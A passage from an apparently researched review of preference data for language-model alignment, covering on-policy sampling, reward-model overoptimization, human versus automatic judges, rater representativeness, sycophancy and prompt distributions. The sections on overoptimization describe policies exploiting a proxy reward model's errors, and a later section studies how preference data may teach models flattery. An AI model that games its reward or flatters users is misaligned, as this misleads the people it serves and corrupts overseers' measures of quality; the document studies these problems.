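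Zhou and colleagues found that, when on-policy and off-policy data are mixed, on-policy responses matter more as rejected answers than as chosen ones. This is probably because a rejected answer is most useful when it contains a mistake the model actually makes, whereas a good answer can come from any source. Semi-online training, described earlier, is another way to reduce the work of sampling.

### What to check before choosing

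A developer with a stored dataset can start with Sun and colleagues' comparison. On 2,000 prompts, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, so a result of 40 percent is clearly below half. The judge introduces more error, because a judge that prefers long answers will favour whichever source has longer answers. Having people label a few hundred of the same comparisons would reveal this bias.

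A developer can also sample about eight answers per prompt and compare the best and worst. If even the best are poor, it is more promising to start with stored answers from a stronger model. If nearly all are good, more sampling adds little. If quality varies widely, the model can learn from its own output, provided the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. To check the judge, the developer can have people relabel some of the stored pairs and measure how often the judge and the original labels each agree with the new labels.

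A short trial run with each kind of data can expose problems that these comparisons miss, such as the collapse with the SLiC loss. The developer should compare the runs by their newly generated answers, not by their losses. This trial is worth repeating after each round, because the better choice for Zephyr changed after one round on stored data.

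## Can an automatic judge replace fresh human labels?

Most online methods take their labels from a reward model or another language model, which was usually trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The response shift then affects the judge instead of the policy, because the judge has to score responses unlike those it learned from. In the Paris example, a judge trained on two-sentence tips can score every new itinerary, but its scores may not match what people would choose.

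### Over-optimizing against a reward model

Measuring this problem directly would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. Since the gold model defined quality, they could see exactly when the proxy's score stopped reflecting quality.

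They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score, and the first is the one that Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO, with d again the square root of the KL divergence:

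Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors build up. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fit Rafailov and colleagues' DPO data about as well as the first formula did.

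Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. Random noise in the proxy's scores has a milder effect. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the score is real, but quality still improves.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like ending training early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

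Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with judges trained on human labels. They split their static comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half, and optimized a policy against one judge while scoring it with the other. The two judges' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, then the judge used in training began to give higher scores than the other. This test probably understates the problem, because both judges were trained on the same kind of data and may share errors.

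### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same ones four times did not. They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the amount of best-of-n sampling that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M.

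Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws with the help of comparisons. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can be at most

s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from about 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations. The useful amount of KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 units. Optimizing past this useful amount mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

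The evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, log M explained 99.0 percent, and M itself explained 57.1 percent. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels and simulated optimization by selecting or reweighting samples instead of training a policy.

Their limit also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without information about which answers are good. Iterative collection breaks this assumption, because earlier labels shape the policy that generates the next answers. The slow growth therefore applies to static datasets, and fresh collection might do better.

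### Retraining the judge on new answers

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during training. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up. After k equal rounds covering a total distance d, the gold score is then d · (a − b · log d + b · log k). Here are the results for a = 1 and b = 0.4, values picked only for illustration:

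| Total distance d | Gold score, one round | Gold score, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 12.2 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 18 | −2.8 | 7.2 |

With a single round, quality peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and returns to its starting level at 12.2. With four rounds, the peak is four times as high and occurs at four times the distance, because the judge is accurate again at the start of each round. Adding rounds cannot raise the peak indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became too short. Retraining the judge also leaves the coefficient *a* unchanged, so it does not remove errors that behave like noise.

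Anthropic tested fresh human labels in a weekly cycle. Bai and colleagues suspected that their judge was unreliable at high scores because it had seen few very good answers. To supply more of them, they had people compare answers from the latest policies each week. They collected data from several versions at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The other used the same number, split evenly among the original model, a version that showed only the sample the judge scored highest out of several, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because only a third of its data came from the weekly policies, the experiment shows the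 value of labelling better answers in general, not of the weekly updates alone.

Even the retrained judge matched crowdworkers' choices less often on newer answers. The match rate was 74 percent on the original model's answers, 70 percent on the selected samples and 67 percent on answers from the weekly policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so some of this drop would probably remain no matter how many new labels Anthropic collected.

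The judge also overestimated how highly crowdworkers would rate the new policies. Much of the gap came from a form of prompt shift. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but crowdworkers tested it over whole conversations, where its earlier replies affected what came next.

Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 were larger. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the chat model. *Llama 2* reports that the reward models' accuracy was still rising with the last batches. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final reward model matched annotators' choices 63.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4 matched them 58.6 percent of the time. The reward model agreed with annotators 80.7 percent of the time when they considered one answer significantly better, but only 54.7 percent when they saw almost no difference.

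Meta's reward models already scored the third version of Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version had a smaller lead, with a win rate above 60 percent. Human evaluators rated the two nearly equal: the largest Llama 2 model won 36 percent of comparisons, tied 31.5 percent and lost the rest. The three tests did not all use the same prompts, but the lead was smaller when the judges had no part in the training. Meta also changed its training algorithm between versions and ran no comparison without fresh labels, so its results show steady progress but not what caused it.

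When Meta trained the third version only on the newest answers, which came from the second version, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

### Looking for the judge's mistakes

New labels are most useful on comparisons that the judge gets wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained language models to find these comparisons. They first trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, with labels from a language model instead of people. When the five models disagree about a pair, at least one must be wrong. On new prompts, the models' average prediction was wrong for 24.3 percent of pairs overall and 40.6 percent of the tenth on which they disagreed most.

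The search is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first policy writes an answer meant to make it hard for the second to get the five models to disagree. The second sees that answer and writes an alternative meant to make them disagree as much as possible. The researchers flagged any pair with more disagreement than 90 percent of the pairs from the untrained policies. After training, 9.6 percent of all pairs were both flagged and wrong, up from 4.4 percent.

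It is doubtful that this saves human labels. After training, 29.7 percent of the flagged pairs were errors, while the figures for the untrained policies imply a rate of about 44 percent. An annotator who checked only flagged pairs would therefore have found more errors per label without the game. The overall error rate also fell, from 34.3 to 19.4 percent. The game produces more useful pairs for each pair generated, but generating text usually costs less than labeling it. Disagreement also cannot reveal errors that all five models share. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so nobody yet knows whether that would make a better judge.

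In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained their judge, a reward model, over eight rounds. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and had people carefully label a small part. In each round, they found human-labelled pairs that the current reward model judged wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Once the reward model was good enough, they used it to help filter the remaining millions of pairs automatically, leaving 26 million for training.

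The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 percent. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without this checking did not improve on the initial model.

Tests within a single round show what people added. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. A separate test compared ways of organizing the human work:

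| What annotators had | Gain over the initial model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and written criteria | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a checking procedure | +3.2 |

A quick human choice between two answers, which is what most preference datasets contain, was therefore only slightly more useful than a language model's label, while careful checking was much more useful. Liu and colleagues worked with stored answers, so their method improves the labels but doesn't ensure that the judge has been trained on a particular policy's current answers.

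### The case for automatic judges

The most obvious argument for an automatic judge is speed. To evaluate their proxies, Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million answers, which no team of annotators could do for every experiment. Meta used its reward models to choose between candidate versions and used human evaluation only for major ones. It also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and found that the reward models' scores tracked these ratings well.

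Human labels are also inconsistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. The largest judge, which was trained on those crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many people's choices averages out some individual mistakes.

A language model can also judge answers by written principles, which a developer can set, inspect and change without collecting a new dataset. Liu and colleagues' table shows that written criteria also help human annotators, but people need time to learn new rules.

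The main objection is that a single model's biases affect every label, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Bai and colleagues give an example with two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a confident explanation that wrongly gives the number of electors as 270. Their judge strongly preferred the second. Fresh human labels might not have corrected this, since the crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers containing links that did not work.

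### Do judges like what people like?

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' preferences with votes on question-and-answer sites. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

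Four language models ranked a sample of real answers. The rank correlation with the votes was 0.18 for Claude, 0.00 for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

The researchers also had language models write answers meant to reach each level of engagement, and scored all answers for logic, emotion and expression. For higher target levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, answers with emotional appeal and memorable wording got more votes, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A formula trained to predict the target level of the AI answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 on AI answers and −0.07 on real ones, but a formula trained on real answers reached 0.76 on AI answers.

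Votes depend partly on when an answer appeared and who saw it, and an entertaining answer can win votes without helping the person who asked, so these results do not show that chatbots should write like popular forum posts. When Zhang and colleagues showed 100 annotators pairs of answers and asked which they would like or endorse, the annotators chose the ordinary AI answer over the matched real one 60.4 percent of the time. The same answers can therefore do well in side-by-side comparisons and badly when judged by votes.

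An automatic judge trained on side-by-side choices learns only the first of these standards, and fresh labels from the same annotators would not teach it the second. Neither the judge nor the labels measure whether an answer helped the chatbot user who asked for it, so some researchers have begun to build reward models from chat logs.

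## Whose preferences do static datasets record?

Much of the research described so far relies on the same few public datasets. Bai and colleagues released their 2022 comparisons as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". GPT-4 made all the judgments in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collected votes from visitors to a public website. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid people from many countries to talk with 21 models.

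| Dataset | Judges | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data | About 162,000 comparisons | Pick the more helpful and honest answer or, in a separate task, the more harmful one |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | About 340,000 pairs | Score four answers from 1 to 5 on four written criteria |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | About 90,000 volunteers | About 240,000 votes | Vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad" |
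| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | About 68,000 rated answers | Move a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |

### The labellers and their instructions

Most of the HH-RLHF data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic gave regular work to about 30 people, chosen for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether their preferences agreed with anyone else's. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, 20 had a degree and none was over 54.

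The instructions largely left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but Anthropic gave them some guidance. Longer instructions described a polite assistant that helps as a friend or an expert would, and staff discussed hard cases with the regular workers on Slack. The labels therefore reflect some of Anthropic's views as well as the workers' own. Anthropic has since described its labellers in more general terms. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that for Claude 3 Anthropic said several outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, and that it made a similar statement for Claude 4.

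GPT-4, not human annotators, made all the judgements in UltraFeedback. It scored four answers to each prompt together, rating each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness against a written description of every score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that wrote the answers, so it sometimes scored its own. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on these scores alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels, where its choices matched the human preference 67 percent of the time on average. Anyone who trains on UltraFeedback today is using the preferences of one model from 2023, which overlap with human preferences but are far from identical to them.

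On Chatbot Arena, the person who judges the answers also asked the question, usually out of curiosity or real need. Voters got no criteria because Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to apply one set to so many people. The average voter cast fewer than three votes, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English. By April 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Voters chose to take part, and people who seek out a website for comparing chatbots may differ from people who use a chatbot at work.

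Kirk and colleagues took the most care in choosing raters. They recruited samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and balanced the numbers between world regions elsewhere. Participants described their background and values, then held six conversations, including two about values and two about controversial topics. The researchers did not tell them what counted as a good answer. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone wrote in English. Because the dataset links each rating to a detailed profile, researchers use it to study how to train models for individual tastes, as in *PRISM-X* (2026).

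### Does it matter who is asked?

Researchers can use PRISM to test whether the choice of judges changes how models rank. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the preferences of different groups. Llama-7B fell seven places when they counted only participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, though the two datasets differ in conversation topics as well as in judges.

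The team then simulated choosing one model for everybody. They drew a group at random, let it pick its favourite model, and calculated how much the rest of the population would like that model. Small groups picked unpopular models more often than large ones. In the US sample, a group of 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the whole population than a mixed group of 100. A group of 100 white participants made a slightly better choice for the population on average, but a worse one for non-white participants.

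No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. When US participants compared the most popular model with three others, they rated it highest only 45 percent of the time. Developers who combine such ratings into one reward are choosing whose preferences to satisfy less, however good the sample is.

### Answers that nobody was offered

A representative panel is still not enough if all the answers its members see come from the same point of view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country.

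The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, they prepared answers that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual freedom. Each participant saw 20 prompts in their own language and, for each one, chose among an answer from each end of a dimension, a balanced answer, and Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

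The secular answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the traditional answer 0. A person's score was the average over their choices, excluding choices of the default answer. In every country most people scored near the middle, but many clearly favored secular answers and many others traditional ones.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides. To measure the overlap with people's preferences, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each dimension and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 percent preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models' typical output.

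The 59 percent figure describes the range of the models' answers, not the share of people who dislike chatbots. Someone may lean towards tradition and still be content with a secular travel tip. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Most interfaces show a labeller at most four answers, so the more direct measurement for preference data is how often a set of four includes each kind of answer. Averaged over the models, four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival answer 30 percent of the time. Sampling more randomly did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

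### Why fresh sampling doesn't supply the missing answers

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One person would want an answer that draws on their faith, and another would want secular comfort. If all the candidates are secular, both people will choose on other grounds, perhaps warmth or length, and their labels may be identical. As in Kim and colleagues' theory, a comparison shows how much someone values a feature only if the two answers differ in it, so collecting more comparisons between secular answers would not show how much either person values faith.

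Drawing new answers from the same model mostly repeats the problem. If a set of four independent samples includes at least one traditional answer 15 percent of the time, each sample has about a 4 percent chance of being traditional. Only about 8 percent of new pairs would then contain one traditional answer and one that isn't. If the labelers have opposing tastes, their labels on those pairs partly cancel out.

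Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could overcome this. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label answers as if it always favoured one value, so disagreement between people played no part. They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and groups of four answers that the Llama model wrote when asked to represent diverse values. With either of the first two sets, DPO and simple imitation of the chosen answers produced win rates close to chance. So did GRPO, even though it generates new answers throughout training. With the third set, the same methods reached win rates of around 70 to 90 percent.

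The GRPO result is the clearest evidence that sampling new answers does not solve the problem. The model generated new answers and a consistent judge scored them, but too few of the answers expressed the value that the judge rewarded. GPT-4o supplied the labels and evaluated the trained models, so the exact win rates depend on how it interprets the values. Its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference, because it judged all three sets.

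A simple remedy is to ask one model for four differing answers in a single response. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default. The method resembles the designed comparisons that Kim and colleagues analysed, where a developer picks answers for what they can reveal. Its drawback is that answers a model seldom gives by itself are less on-policy.

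The team used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to tell a minority view from a mistake.

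### Preference pairs made from survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) argues that even these newer datasets fall short. More than 65 percent of PRISM's participants were white, and over 40 percent came from the United Kingdom or the United States. Community Alignment covers few countries outside the West. *PLURAL* reports three, although only Brazil and India obviously qualify. It also criticizes both datasets for mainly recording reactions to ordinary assistant answers, which mix cultural values with style and general quality.

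Their alternative begins with the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept only questions about what people ought to do and sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. A language model received a respondent's background and answers, then wrote a realistic request for advice and two answers, one that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

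Each generated pair contrasts values by design, which solves the problem of missing answers. The pairs also largely preserved the survey's differences between countries. A classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the survey answers and 78 percent of the time using the generated pairs. Training Llama 3.1 8B on one country's pairs moved it closer to that country's profile in a separate study of cultures, with up to 27.7 percent less error than strong alternatives.

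The weakness is that the survey's respondents never compared two chatbot answers. A parent may tell an interviewer that children should be obedient and still want a chatbot to set out both sides of a family argument. The human evaluation doesn't show which answers people would rather receive, because the team asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which answer was more typical of their country's values. They tended to pick the answers from the model trained on PLURAL.

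### Does a rating record a preference?

People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion about. Political scientists have known this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data also contain such "non-attitudes". They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

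Some PRISM participants gave the same reply very different ratings on different occasions. One saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

To see how common this is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent). They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of pairs. One person gave the maximum score to one request for help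 overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to another.

Preference training already accounts for people's inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry model treats every choice as partly random, so picking the same answer 75 percent of the time indicates a mild preference for it. Researchers can also estimate how reliable each rater is, and random errors average out over many labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rating errors are not random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Averaging more labels from the same people would not remove this bias.

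This evidence is suggestive, but the rating scale could produce part of the pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency will tend to go together. The PRISM participants also saw up to four answers at once, and the same greeting may look better or worse depending on the others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. They have not yet shown that removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model. Developers could check their own data by showing raters a few items twice.

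Comparisons also seem to keep their meaning longer than scores do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those in 2023. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024.

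A stored label ranking answer A above answer B may therefore stay correct after people no longer find either acceptable, and training on it would still teach a model to prefer A. This form of rater shift affects even a dataset whose original judges were representative. For absolute ratings, Chen and colleagues suggest including some unchanged models in every new round as a reference. In their data, this reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

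### Is sycophancy already in the data?

If people prefer answers that agree with them, a model can learn flattery from a stored dataset of their preferences, without feedback from live users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They used a language model to identify users' claims, assess whether each claim was valid, and score each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

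| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

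Agreement is often the right response, so the last two rows matter most. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that human feedback in general teaches flattery. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on the invalid moral and personal claims. Arena voters judged answers to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF workers played the part of a user.

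A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the chosen answer in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. Under the penalized objective with β at 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers over the other by exp(0.35/0.1), or roughly 35. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3. These estimates assume that raters preferred agreement itself, rather than something that tends to accompany it, so the true effect is probably smaller.

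Community Alignment does best in this comparison, but Meta researchers produced both the dataset and the study, which share three authors. When two other language models did the grading, the overall preference was still for agreement, and Community Alignment still had the smallest gap. The reason for the difference is less certain because the datasets differ in their annotators, prompts and candidate answers. Seeing four answers that represent different values may make people think harder about which one they endorse.

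### How much do these labels change a model's values?

Concern about whose views a dataset contains assumes that preference training passes those views on to the model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that it often passes on very little. They defined a model's value on a topic as how often its answers support it, oppose it or stay neutral, and measured this with 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages of training.

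The first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, had the larger effect, and each model picked up the typical stance of its examples. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer.

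Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed these stances much less. After training on UltraFeedback, the share of neutral answers on abortion, immigration and climate change fell by 5 to 18 points with PPO, 10 to 13 points with DPO, and 10 to 24 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, which seems fair for most of them but an understatement for the largest.

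The researchers attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers usually taking the same stance. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, so models learn style from the labels. To test this, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO made a small Llama model 53 points more likely to support immigration. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, since it had rarely opposed immigration before. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty, because a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

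The opinions of HH-RLHF's few regular workers have therefore probably influenced the political stances of models trained on their labels less than one would expect from the number of workers. The examples a model imitates before it is trained on those labels deserve at least as much scrutiny. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

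## Do the prompts in static datasets match what people ask?

Public prompt collections cover most kinds of requests that people send to chatbots, but in different proportions. They contain more English and more writing tasks than current use, and fewer requests for practical advice. It is less clear how much this prompt shift harms a model, because much of what a model learns on one set of prompts carries over to another.

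### Where the prompts come from

The prompts in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM were collected in settings unlike most chatbot use. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers made up requests as part of a paid task, and visitors to Chatbot Arena came to compare chatbots. Two thirds of PRISM's conversations were, by design, about values or controversial topics.

Companies can draw prompts from their own users, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but outsiders can rarely check how well these prompts match current use. *Decoding Alignment*, which examined published documents for six model families, found that developers mostly explain how they use preference data but give few details about how they select prompts.

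Researchers without such access often build preference pairs from recorded conversations. WildChat gave people free use of a chatbot in return for permission to record what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of about a million conversations, and neither dataset comes from a random sample of chatbot users.

### Topics and purposes

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, made the closest comparison. They took OpenAI's categories and applied them to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia, recorded between April 2023 and July 2025. They then set the results beside OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT worldwide. The last column adds the shares for September 2026, which Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compiled from OpenAI's data files for the marketing news site PPC Land. All figures are percentages:

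| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, in Ma and colleagues' comparison | ChatGPT, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.2 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| Practical guidance | 14.7 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Self-expression | 16.7 | 7.5 | – |
| Technical help | 9.0 | – | 4.6 |
| Related to work | 61.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Wants a task done | 74.8 | 39.8 | – |
| Wants information or advice | 13.9 | 42.1 | – |

Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, and answers to questions about health and fitness. WildChat users asked for it half as often as ChatGPT users did, and they were nearly twice as likely to want a task done.

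Timing probably explains part of the difference in work use. According to Rijo, 51.6 percent of ChatGPT requests were related to work in July 2024, about the same as the 51.0 percent that Ma and colleagues found in a sample of WildChat conversations from the United States. WildChat may reflect an earlier stage of chatbot use. Timing explains the difference in tasks less well. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, users asked ChatGPT to do a task in only 40 percent of messages.

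Another difference is that OpenAI classifies single messages, while Ma and colleagues report shares of conversations, so long conversations count for more in OpenAI's figures. Tutoring and health conversations in the Australian data averaged 3.13 turns, while translations averaged 1.35. But even if all practical guidance conversations averaged 3.13 turns, compared with a WildChat average of about 2.5, practical guidance would still make up only about 18 percent of messages.

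Ma and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect how Australians use chatbots, but warn that the comparison was not controlled. The sample looks unusual. It contains twice as much Persian as Chinese, and the share of self-expression rose from under 10 percent in most of 2024 to 60 percent in June 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study that OpenAI summarized, found that self-expression remained a small part of ChatGPT use over the same period. A few heavy users may account for much of the Australian pattern.

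Donated chat histories record what people typed into the ordinary product rather than an unusual website. For a separate paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. They also found local uses that don't show up in OpenAI's broad categories, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. The participants did paid online tasks and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries either.

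Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used a larger American panel. It sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 into 28 subjects. Health was the largest, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. OpenAI's seven broad topics count health as part of practical guidance, so a dataset could have the right share of practical guidance and still contain almost no medical questions.

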